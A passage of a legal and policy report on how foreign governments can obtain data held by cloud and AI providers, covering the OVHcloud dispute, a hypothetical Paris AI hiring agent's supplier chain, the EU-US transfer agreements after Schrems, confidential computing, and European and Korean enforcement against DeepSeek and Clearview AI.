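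EU law also limits foreign governments' access to data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's demand for personal data isn't enforceable by itself unless it rests on an international agreement such as an MLAT, though a company may still find another legal basis for the transfer. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds similar protection for non-personal data such as factory records. Cloud providers must take technical, legal and organizational measures to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if access would conflict with European law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and proportionate and allows a court to review the provider's objections and take European legal interests into account. Even then, the provider may hand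 over only the minimum amount of data, and it must usually tell the customer first.

These rules cannot cancel an American warrant, but in some cases they make it illegal to comply with one. The provider can then argue this to the American judge, and it risks a penalty at home if it complies. Canada and France have disputed how strong that argument is.

### OVHcloud between Canada and France

OVHcloud, the largest French cloud provider, has a subsidiary in Montreal. On April 19, 2024, a court in Ontario ordered both companies to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police subscriber information and metadata linked to four IP addresses. The order did not cover the content of any messages. The servers were in France, the United Kingdom and Australia.

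A French law from 1968, strengthened in 2022, forbids French companies to give economically sensitive information to foreign authorities except through official channels. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, those responsible for a violation faced up to six months in prison and fines of up to 90,000 euros. The French economy ministry wrote twice that the law applied to this data. In February 2025 the justice ministry promised to speed up a treaty request if Canada made one, and OVHcloud had already secured the data so that it would be available, but the police insisted on direct disclosure.

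On September 25, 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critical account by a Canadian lawyer, describes her reasoning. She held that the parent company had a "virtual presence" in Canada because it ran a unified global business that offered services there. She also found that the subsidiary had enough connection to the data, partly because it had once helped the police with an IP address in Germany. She considered the treaty one of several options open to investigators, not a required step. She gave the French law little weight because France rarely enforced it and she saw no real risk of prosecution.

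The critic objects to each step. The idea of a virtual presence comes from a 2018 case about Craigslist. Craigslist had said in advance that it would obey a Canadian order, while OVHcloud's parent company refused. A subsidiary does not control its parent, so the Montreal company could only pass a request along. Treating past help as evidence of control will lead other subsidiaries to refuse. The critic's strongest complaint is that the French law binds a company even if prosecutors rarely use it, and that Canada would hardly accept a French court ordering a company in Toronto to break Canadian law.

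Judges had discounted this law before Perkins-McVey did. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held, in a civil suit against two French aircraft makers, that the same statute did not stop an American court from ordering the companies to produce documents. Judges who apply comity look at the penalty a company is likely to face. That is sensible enough in a single case, but it rewards governments that punish their own companies for cooperating with foreign courts.

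In October 2025 OVHcloud asked a higher court to review the decision. In July 2026 it announced that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice, and that they would contest the charges (OVHcloud, 2026). French authorities had indicated that they could handle a treaty request within weeks, so the police could have obtained the data that way more than a year earlier.

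Canada's Parliament has been considering a more explicit power in the *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), which has reached third reading. According to Geist (2026), a critic of the bill, it would let courts authorize the police to request subscriber information and transmission data directly from foreign platforms.

### What an order reaches in the Paris chain

Suppose American investigators suspect one of the applicants in Paris of defrauding an American company, and want whatever data the hiring agent's chain holds about the applicant. The employer and the developer are French and have no business in the United States.

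| Company | What it may hold | How American investigators could get it |
|---|---|---|
| American model company | The CV and the results from the other services | A warrant, wherever inference ran |
| American personality test company | The applicant's answers | A warrant or subpoena |
| British identity check company | The passport scan and photograph | An order under the British agreement if it covers such a company, or else a treaty request |
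| Skills platform in Singapore | Samples of the applicant's work | A request to Singapore, unless the company also does business in the United States |
| Swiss salary tool | The applicant's current pay | A request to Switzerland, or a warrant to the tool's cloud provider if that is American |

The model company is by far the best target. The other services' results all pass through its model, so investigators might learn most of what happened in five countries without contacting four of them. The American law probably covers such a company, since the 1986 Act applies to firms that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". The European law may be narrower, because it covers services that let users communicate and those in which data storage is a defining feature. It probably includes a chatbot that saves conversations, but it might not include a service that answers a request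 and deletes the text.

However, an order to the model company covers only what the company has or controls. The company never received the passport scan, which the agent's software sent straight to London. It has no contract with the skills platform and no right to demand anything from it. Sánchez cited an earlier case in which a court held that a company may have to produce documents that another company holds, but only if it controls them.

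If anyone in the chain has that kind of control, it is probably the employer. European law requires its processors to follow its instructions about the data and to delete or return the data when their work ends. The same duties bind their subcontractors, so legal control tends to extend down the chain from the company that started the task. If the employer were American, a court in New York could order it to collect records from its suppliers in London and Zurich. By the same reasoning, a French court has more reach over the later hops through the employer than an American court has through the model company, at least where there are contracts. A tool chosen at run time may not have one. Any services that the skills platform's own agent called are a further step away from the employer.

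The e-Evidence Regulation similarly requires investigators to send an order to the controller first. They may go to a processor only if they cannot identify the controller despite reasonable efforts, or if approaching the controller might harm the investigation.

### Records that disappear

All these powers work only if someone has kept a record. The emails in Dublin would have stayed there for years if no one had deleted them, whereas a model company may keep the text of a call for a few weeks or, under some contracts, not at all. Under the 1986 Act, the government can require a provider to preserve records while it applies for a warrant, and the European law allows a preservation order lasting 60 days. Both cover only data that the company still has when the request arrives.

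Chains of delegation make this worse because investigators often learn about one company only from the records of the one before it. Suppose every company keeps its logs for 30 days and takes the ordinary European deadline of ten days to answer an order. Investigators who start two weeks after the event reach the first company on day 14, the second on day 24 and the third on day 34, when its logs are gone. If reaching one company requires a treaty request that takes months, the logs of every company after it will be gone too.

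A court can order a company to stop deleting data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers and authors suing it for copyright infringement wanted the output as evidence. The order lasted until September and overrode deletion promises OpenAI had made to users in many countries, though it didn't affect business customers whose contracts ruled out any storage. A state can also require companies to keep logs, but the longer companies keep logs, the more data every other government with power over those companies can demand.

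### Orders that conflict

Two countries can issue conflicting orders about the same log. An American court might order the model company to keep and disclose the applicant's CV, while the French data protection authority, after a complaint from the applicant, orders it to delete the CV and disclose nothing. The company could not use the CLOUD Act's ground for objecting, because France has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. It would have to rely on comity, under which the court considers the likely penalty for breaking the foreign law. European data protection law would probably carry more weight than the French statute did in Ontario, since European regulators have fined several companies hundreds of millions of euros for breaking it. The American judge might still find that the investigation mattered more, or that a treaty request would take too long for a log about to expire.

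Companies can avoid some of these conflicts by leaving less data with outside providers. If the developer in Paris runs an open model on its own servers, or pays for a service that stores nothing, an American warrant to a model company will yield little or nothing. The developer can also restrict the catalogue to tools from countries whose orders it is prepared to deal with. If it does neither, the agent's choice of tool also determines which governments can demand the applicant's data. Courts in Singapore could reach one applicant's work samples and courts in India the next applicant's, likely without either applicant knowing.

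## Three agreements on sending European data to the United States

Once a European's data reaches an American company, European regulators have little say over what American authorities do with it. EU law therefore regulates the sender. Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only if the data keeps its protection after it leaves. The EU has had a version of this rule since 1995, to stop companies from avoiding European privacy law by moving data abroad.

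The easiest way to meet the rule is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. Without one, a company usually signs standard contractual clauses with the recipient. These clauses, written by the Commission, commit the recipient to European standards and let the people whose data it receives enforce many of its promises. A multinational can instead adopt binding corporate rules for its whole group, if regulators approve them. Exceptions also cover particular cases, such as booking a foreign hotel for a traveler.

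The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the Commission has never found that the country as a whole protects personal data adequately. It has approved three arrangements with the American government, each covering only the companies that sign up. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two and is now considering a challenge to the third. An agent in Paris that sends a CV to an American model company must rely on either the third agreement or the standard contractual clauses.

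### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out three conditions in its *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023). Under these guidelines, a transfer occurs when the GDPR applies to the sender's handling of the data, the sender discloses the data or makes it available to another controller or processor, and that recipient is in a country outside the European Economic Area.

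Sending data counts as a transfer under the GDPR only if the recipient is a separate controller or processor. According to JD Supra's *The Interplay Between GDPR's Article 3*, an employee who opens the company's files on a business trip to India is not making a transfer, but companies in the same group may make one when they share data. *What is a Personal Data Transfer?*, a note by the law firm Byrne Wallace Shields, gives the example of an Irish subsidiary that sends employees' data to its parent company abroad for processing. The transfer rules apply even if the GDPR already binds the recipient, because the recipient's government may have access to the data and European regulators may struggle to enforce the GDPR there.

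The words "makes available" cover data that never moves. If engineers at a foreign affiliate can open a file in a Frankfurt data center, the European company has transferred the file to them. So a developer that runs inference only in Europe may still be transferring data, depending on who can read the logs.

TikTok has tested this reading in court. Its European headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises it for the whole EU. In September 2021 the commission opened an inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China. TikTok kept European users' data outside China, but neither side disputed that staff in China could reach it remotely, according to Echo Live's *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court*. In 2025 TikTok admitted that a limited amount of the data had been on servers in China, after telling the regulator for years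 that none was.

In May 2025 the commission fined TikTok 530 million euros. PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal* gives the split as 485 million for failing to ensure adequate protection and 45 million for not telling users about China. The commission also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply with the law within six months.

TikTok appealed. Under Irish law the appeal automatically froze the fine but not the suspension, so the company asked for a separate stay. According to the High Court's judgment in *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that without one it would have to spend billions of euros it could never recover, and the regulator pointed to the rights of 159 million monthly users. The court granted the stay in November 2025. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the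 court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the damage to TikTok nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court kept the stay in place in April 2026.

In June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law. TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that the data will be safe abroad. The judge, Rory Mulcahy, held that the company must be able to demonstrate this, as *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains. He also held that a regulator can prove a breach by identifying a gap in the company's assessment, without studying the foreign country's laws itself. This makes the rule much easier to enforce when data goes to countries whose surveillance laws are hard to determine.

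But Mulcahy set aside the corrective orders. The commission had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's program of European data centers and pseudonymized data, did not justify a different approach. Transfers could therefore continue while the commission reconsidered, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*. At the end of June, almost five years after the inquiry began, the commission said only that it would decide on fresh sanctions "in the coming period", as The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reports.

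### Safe Harbor, 2000 to 2015

The first agreement with the United States, Safe Harbor, dealt only with companies. The Commission approved it in 2000. Each year, a participating American company declared to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles. If it did not follow them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, could pursue it for deception. The principles did not apply where national security or law enforcement required an exception.

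In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from Facebook, Google and other American companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where the agency could get it. The regulator declined to investigate because the Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. Schrems sued, and the Irish High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

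In October 2015, in the judgment known as Schrems I, the Court of Justice held that a national regulator must examine such a complaint even when the Commission has made an adequacy decision, though only the Court can annul the decision. It then went further than the question required and read "adequate" to mean "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. Safe Harbor could not meet that standard, because it bound only the companies, and the Commission had made no finding that American law limited what the government could do. The Court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that people must be able to go to court about it.

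More than 4,000 companies lost their legal basis that day. European regulators gave them until the end of January 2016 to find another, and most signed standard contractual clauses. In 2016 Hamburg's regulator fined Adobe, Unilever and the drinks company Punica a total of 28,000 euros for switching too slowly. Like Safe Harbor, the clauses did not bind the National Security Agency, so the data remained just as exposed.

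### Privacy Shield, 2016 to 2020

The Commission and the American government quickly negotiated a replacement. Privacy Shield, approved in July 2016, kept self-certification but had more detailed rules for companies and stronger enforcement (Nash, 2025, *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*). It also addressed surveillance for the first time. The US government gave written assurances about how its agencies collected data, and an ombudsperson in the State Department would handle Europeans' complaints. More than 5,000 companies joined.

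Schrems had meanwhile learned that Facebook relied mainly on standard contractual clauses, and he rewrote his complaint to target those transfers. The Irish regulator suspected that the clauses were invalid and took the matter to court, and the case returned to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In July 2020, in Schrems II, the Court of Justice ruled on both the clauses and Privacy Shield.

The Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield because of two American surveillance powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American providers without an individual warrant. Executive Order 12333 covers collection that takes place largely outside the United States. The court found that neither limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce any rights against the agencies in court. Privacy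 Shield's ombudsperson did not make up for this, since the office was part of the State Department and could not bind the agencies.

The court upheld the clauses but made them much more demanding. A contract cannot bind a foreign government, so the sender must check whether the law in the recipient's country would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. If it would, the sender must add further protection or stop sending the data. If the sender does neither, the regulator must stop the transfer. There was no grace period after this ruling. Companies switched to the clauses again, and in 2021 the Commission issued a new version that requires both parties to document their assessment of the local law.

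In August 2020 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna that Schrems founded, filed 101 complaints about European websites that sent visitors' data to Google or Facebook. Regulators in Austria and France later found that sites using Google's traffic measurement tool had broken the law. But there was no general halt to transfers, and American companies kept serving the European market under the clauses.

### Meta's fine

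Schrems's complaint against Facebook finally led to an order in May 2023, when the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent, Meta, 1.2 billion euros, still the largest fine under the GDPR. Meta had used the 2021 clauses with extra measures of its own, but ITPro's *Meta to fight "unjustified" record $1.3 billion GDPR fine* reports that the regulator found these "did not address the risks" to users' rights. The regulator had originally proposed no fine, and imposed one only because the European Data Protection Board overruled it.

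The regulator also gave Meta five months to suspend further transfers and six months to stop storing unlawfully transferred data in the United States. In July, before either deadline, the Commission approved the third agreement. Meta signed up to it, and the suspension never took effect. European users' data had kept flowing to the United States for the ten years since Schrems's first complaint, despite two annulments and a suspension order.

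Meta may not pay the fine for a long time either. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them. The Irish regulator has imposed about 4.5 billion euros in fines and received barely 20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Meta's challenge in the EU courts could not move forward until February 2026, when the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Meta's subsidiary WhatsApp that companies can sue the data protection board directly (Newman, *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, 2026).

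Ireland's fines, unlike Russia's, are large enough to matter, but companies can postpone paying them for years. Courts hesitate to suspend data transfers when they could not later undo the harm. The GDPR has had more effect on the thousands of ordinary companies that rewrote their contracts after each judgment than on the companies in the cases.

### The Data Privacy Framework and Latombe's challenge

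The third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect on July 10, 2023. Companies still certify themselves and the FTC still enforces their promises. The main changes apply to the government. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 limits intelligence gathering to what is necessary and proportionate. It also provides for a Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies.

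The court is part of the Justice Department. Its judges come from outside the government, serve fixed terms and can lose their posts only for reasons such as misconduct. A European who suspects surveillance first complains to an official in the intelligence services and can then appeal to the court. The reply does not reveal whether there was any surveillance.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament acting as a private citizen, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. On September 3, 2025, the court dismissed his case. It accepted that the review court was independent and impartial, because the safeguards around its judges mattered more than whether a statute had created it. Latombe had also argued that agencies needed permission from a judge or another independent authority before collecting data in bulk, but the General Court answered that Schrems II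 required only a review afterward, which the review court could provide.

His third argument concerned automated decisions. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, and American law has no general equivalent. The General Court thought the gap was small because the GDPR still applies in most such cases to the company that makes the decision, and American laws cover fields such as credit, housing and employment.

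Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds, covering the appointment and dismissal of the review court's judges, its creation by the executive, the lack of prior authorization, and the president's power to secretly change the purposes of bulk collection. Microsoft won permission to intervene on the Commission's side. Microsoft executives Palmer and Benn write in *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows* (2026) that the outcome will decide whether the company and its business customers can keep using the framework.

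Much may depend on whether the judges consider events after July 2023. The General Court assessed American law as it stood then, but Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, points out that the Court of Justice has previously taken later events into account. Several have occurred since July 2023. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. The Attorney General must consult this watchdog when appointing the review court's judges. Nash adds that any president can revoke an executive order at will.

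### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The next setback came from a case unrelated to privacy. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because they did not share his priorities. A 1935 precedent allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that the president must be able to remove FTC members at will because the agency exercises executive power.

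The framework relies on an independent FTC. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 mentions of the FTC in the Commission's decision. The EU's treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection, and noyb argues that a country must have one too for its protection to be essentially equivalent. It says that under the Supreme Court's ruling, the US Constitution forbids the independence EU law requires, so a new administration could not fix the problem.

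noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), a letter to the Commission, extends the argument to the Data Protection Review Court. If Congress cannot create an independent executive body, it reasons, a president cannot create one by order either. The letter asks the Commission to repeal its decision with a transition period, so that companies do not suddenly lose their legal basis as they did in 2015 and 2020.

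The data protection board was more cautious. In July 2026 its chair reminded the Commission that its decision explicitly mentions the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked it to assess closely whether the *Trump v. Slaughter* ruling affects how the framework works (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*).

In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, Duball (2026) reports that officials on both sides defended the framework at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Department of Commerce, said that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and was obliged to do so. He said few complaints reach the FTC because the company must answer them first, and the person can then go to an independent dispute body and to binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that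 the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and did not affect the other transfer tools. The Commission was still assessing the ruling. More than 3,700 organizations were taking part in the framework.

Greenstein's answer shows that the FTC still has its powers, but noyb objects that the president can now control how it uses them. The GDPR lists independent supervision among the factors the Commission must consider, and the Commission relied on it in 2023. Noyb has the stronger argument on this point, but it could still lose in court. The General Court has said that a foreign system needs equivalent safeguards, not identical institutions, and both earlier agreements were struck down because of surveillance, which the FTC does not supervise.

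The argument is weaker when extended to the review court. Christakis, Propp and Swire point out in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to restrict the president, but did not rule against a president or attorney general restricting themselves. The Supreme Court also left open whether judges of this kind can be protected from dismissal, and kept an older rule that allows this protection for junior officers. They also say the attorney general's regulation binds the government until the government repeals it through a public procedure that gives reasons. These points do not answer noyb's simpler objection that the president can revoke the underlying order, but that was just as true before the ruling.

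If the framework fell, the effect on companies would depend on whether the Court of Justice objected to the FTC or to the limits on surveillance. Christakis and colleagues say that most transfers to the United States already rest on standard contractual clauses, which never depended on the FTC. If the court objected only to the FTC, companies could switch to the clauses, as they did before. Wilson Sonsini's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) raises doubt about this option, because companies have generally assumed an independent FTC when assessing transfers under the clauses. If the court instead found the limits on surveillance inadequate, the clauses would be at risk too, because the same limits protect data whichever legal tool a company uses to send it.

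In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Skadden expects the Commission to leave its decision in place, so judges will probably decide whether it stands. Latombe's appeal is pending, but he brought his case long before *Slaughter*. Schrems plans a separate challenge based on that ruling. His lawyers were drafting it in August, but he had not filed it by November 19.

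### Text that a model has to read

Schrems II left companies to work out what further protection could make a transfer lawful. The data protection board addressed this in its Recommendations 01/2020, finalized in June 2021. It considered cases in which the authorities in the recipient's country had excessive powers and a technical measure had to keep the data from them.

| What the foreign company does with the data | Could the board find an effective measure? |
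|---|---|
| Stores an encrypted backup | Yes, if the sender or someone it trusts in Europe keeps the keys |
| Analyzes records without names | Yes, if only the sender can link them to people, even using what the authorities already know |
| Has to read the data to do its work | No, given the technology of the time |

An ordinary model call belongs in the last row. The developer's software encrypts the CV on its way to the model company, and the company may encrypt any copy it stores. But the model cannot use encrypted text, so the server decrypts the CV before running the model on it. While the model runs, the company that controls the server can read the text, and a government can order that company to copy it. Austria's regulator reasoned similarly about Google's traffic measurement tool, finding that encryption did not help because Google held the keys.

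Some methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but they have been far too slow for large language models. Removing names from the CV helps only a little, since an employer, a degree and a few dates often identify a person.

Calls to American models can still be legal, because the board objects only where the authorities' powers go beyond what EU law accepts. While the Commission's 2023 decision stands, a company may treat American law as adequate on that point, including for transfers under the clauses. If the Court of Justice finds the American limits on surveillance insufficient, a French developer will no longer be able to rely on the clauses for an ordinary model call, because no added measure would satisfy the board. Transfers to countries with broad surveillance powers and no adequacy decision already face this problem.

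Since 2021, a technology called confidential computing has weakened the board's premise. The chip processes data in a sealed area with encrypted memory, so the server's operator cannot look inside. The customer's software first gets a signed statement from the chip identifying the program the chip is running, a step known as attestation, and sends the text only if that program is the expected one. Nvidia added this mode to its main AI chips in 2023, and the large cloud companies rent out machines that have it. In 2024 tests by the company Phala, typical language model queries ran less than 7 percent slower in this mode.

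This protection is much harder to get from an ordinary model service. Model companies that keep their customers' inputs to investigate misuse need to be able to read them. A developer can run an open model on confidential machines, but can't use the best closed models this way unless their owners offer the same arrangement.

The protection also has limits against a government. The customer must trust the chip's maker, usually an American company, which controls the keys behind the signed statement. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted such keys from current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. They needed physical access to the machine, and chipmakers do not promise protection against attacks that require it. But the company that hosts the model has that access, and a court would order that company to help.

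The board's recommendations predate these chips and left room for new technology, so a company could argue that a sealed machine meets the standard even though the text is briefly readable inside it. After the TikTok judgment, the company would need to be able to show this to a regulator. Companies cannot ignore the recommendations either, and Baker McKenzie, in a note updated in January 2026, still tells them to assess transfers in light of them.

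Confidential computing also protects data only in the step that uses it. The salary tool in Zurich and the skills platform in Singapore have to read what the Paris agent sends them. The EU has an adequacy decision for Switzerland but not for Singapore. If Singapore's surveillance laws fell short of EU standards, the developer would need the same sealed machines there, and at any new platform the agent picked at run time.

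## DeepSeek and Clearview AI: orders against companies with no local office

The GDPR's transfer rules rely on a sender in Europe, such as the employer in the Paris example. Some foreign companies get Europeans' data without such a sender. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, receives it directly from people who type into its chatbot. Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from public websites and sells police a tool for searching them. Neither had an office or a legal representative in the EU when regulators there first acted against it.

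The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. Regulators said the GDPR covered DeepSeek because the company offered services to people in the EU, and Clearview because it monitored their behavior. Both companies answered that European law did not apply to them, and the regulators then had to find something in their own countries to act against.

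### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

DeepSeek's free app reached the top of the American iPhone download chart in January 2025, soon after the company released its R1 model. According to its privacy policy, the app stored users' data in China. On January 28, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what data it collected and why. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

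The Garante confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. On January 30 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order, published as the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists breaches of seven articles of the GDPR, including the failure to appoint a representative in the EU.

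The Garante addressed this order to two DeepSeek companies in China, not to Italian internet providers, so its effect on the website depended on whether DeepSeek complied. Christakis and Raj (2026) found in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the ban was still in force in January 2026. DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case after the company promised clearer warnings about false answers.

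A company with no EU office has no lead regulator there, so each national authority can act alone. Authorities in about a dozen other EU countries opened inquiries or received complaints. Ireland's regulator asked DeepSeek for information in January 2025 and a year later had published nothing about the outcome.

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection regulator asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. The regulator decided against a fine because it could not enforce one in China, according to The Edge Singapore. On June 27, it announced that it had instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

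Anyone can send a platform such a notice, and the platform must review it but does not have to agree. A platform can become liable for illegal content it knows about, but a notice establishes that knowledge only if the illegality is clear without a detailed legal examination. That was hard to show in a dispute about data transfers. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that the method makes Apple and Google "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complex privacy cases, and that an app could become illegal in one EU country and stay legal in another.

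Christakis also doubts Berlin's legal theory that DeepSeek broke a transfer rule. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a person who types into a foreign company's app is not making a transfer, because the person is neither a controller nor a processor. Berlin did mention in its statement that DeepSeek passes the data to Chinese processors, which might count as a transfer by DeepSeek under the guidelines. Even so, Apple's lawyers could hardly have settled the question from a notice.

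Apple and Google refused to block the DeepSeek app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection announced a complaint against their refusal, possibly followed by out-of-court dispute settlement, in the *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The app was still in the German stores in January 2026.

Greece made a narrower demand, that DeepSeek appoint a representative in the EU. A week after the Greek regulator's interim ruling in May 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Regulators and users now have a contact in Europe. But a regulator cannot collect DeepSeek's fines from Prighter, because the GDPR does not make a representative liable for the company's breaches, as the EU's e-Evidence rules can.

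### South Korea and the prompts sent to ByteDance

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on January 15, 2025. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission had to send its questions by email because the company had no representative there. On February 15, at the commission's recommendation, DeepSeek suspended new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

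In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking or telling the users. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) names one of the Chinese companies as Volcano, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Volcano had received the text users typed and information about their devices. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud for security and to improve the app. The commission thought the text was unnecessary for those purposes, and DeepSeek stopped sending it on April 10.

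The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. That figure matches 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count a person who used the app every day as 30 users. The real number is probably much lower.

DeepSeek passed users' text to ByteDance without their knowledge, much as an AI agent's supplier might pass data to another company. South Korean investigators detected the calls to ByteDance's servers, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. A regulator can observe data leaving a phone in Seoul but not traffic between two servers in China, so if DeepSeek had forwarded the text from its own machines, the commission would have had to rely on the company's answers.

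The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the text it had sent to Volcano, publish its privacy policy in Korean and keep a local representative. DeepSeek had ten days to accept these recommendations and 60 days to report on them. It reopened downloads on April 28, after about ten weeks. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, though Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only in part. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

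DeepSeek also gave Korean users a way to refuse the use of their text for training, and it added an age check. In December 2025, its privacy policy for Europeans still did not clearly offer this option, according to Christakis and Raj. They attribute the difference to the company's commercial incentives and the commission's reputation for tough enforcement. According to IAPP, the commission had required the deletion of an AI model after an illegal transfer of data to China in an earlier case involving the payment company Kakao Pay.

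The two countries also made different demands. The Korean commission did not restrict existing users, and it listed the steps DeepSeek had to take to resume downloads. Italy prohibited all processing two days after its first letter, though only after DeepSeek had denied that the law applied. The Korean commission can check the app and its privacy policy from Seoul, but it has to rely on DeepSeek and Volcano to confirm that the old text has been deleted from servers in China.

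### The model that stayed available

DeepSeek offers a chatbot, but it has also published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers learned in training, under a license that lets anyone run the model. Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud on January 29, 2025, and Amazon followed on January 30, the day of the Italian order. A customer who uses one of these copies sends text to Microsoft or Amazon, not to DeepSeek.

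Italy's order covers DeepSeek's app, website, software and related services, but it does not stop an Italian company from running the model's weights on its own servers. In an interview reported by Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*, the chair of the Korean commission called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", provided the authorities watch for security problems. Luxembourg's regulator advised people not to install the model's files, but its advice was not binding.

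It makes sense for a privacy regulator to stop at blocking the service, because its main complaint was that personal data went to China. Blocking the service does much less for a government that distrusts the model itself, because nobody can recall published weights. The US Navy banned DeepSeek partly over concerns about the model's origin. Published weights also limit a state's power to withhold its own companies' models.

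### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview had collected more than 30 billion photographs by 2024. European regulators found that it had no legal basis for turning the faces in them into searchable codes, and ordered it to stop and to delete Europeans' data.

| Regulator | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | 20 million euros |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | 7.5 million pounds |
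| Greece | July 2022 | 20 million euros |
| France | October 2022 | 20 million euros |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | May 2023 | 5.2 million euros |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | 30.5 million euros |

Clearview has apparently paid none of these fines. The five from EU countries total almost 96 million euros. France had given the company two months to comply and set a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day after that. The French penalty of 5.2 million euros covers 52 days. The Dutch regulator threatened the company with another 5.1 million euros in penalties if the violations continued.

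Clearview says it has no place of business or customers in the EU. Its assets are in the United States, where courts generally refuse to enforce another government's fines. DeepSeek's position in China would have been similar if Berlin had fined it.

Clearview did challenge its British fine, and in October 2023 a tribunal canceled it on jurisdictional grounds. The tribunal accepted that the company's work was related to monitoring people in Britain. But Clearview's customers by then were foreign police and security agencies and their contractors, and the tribunal held that data protection law did not cover the activities of foreign governments.

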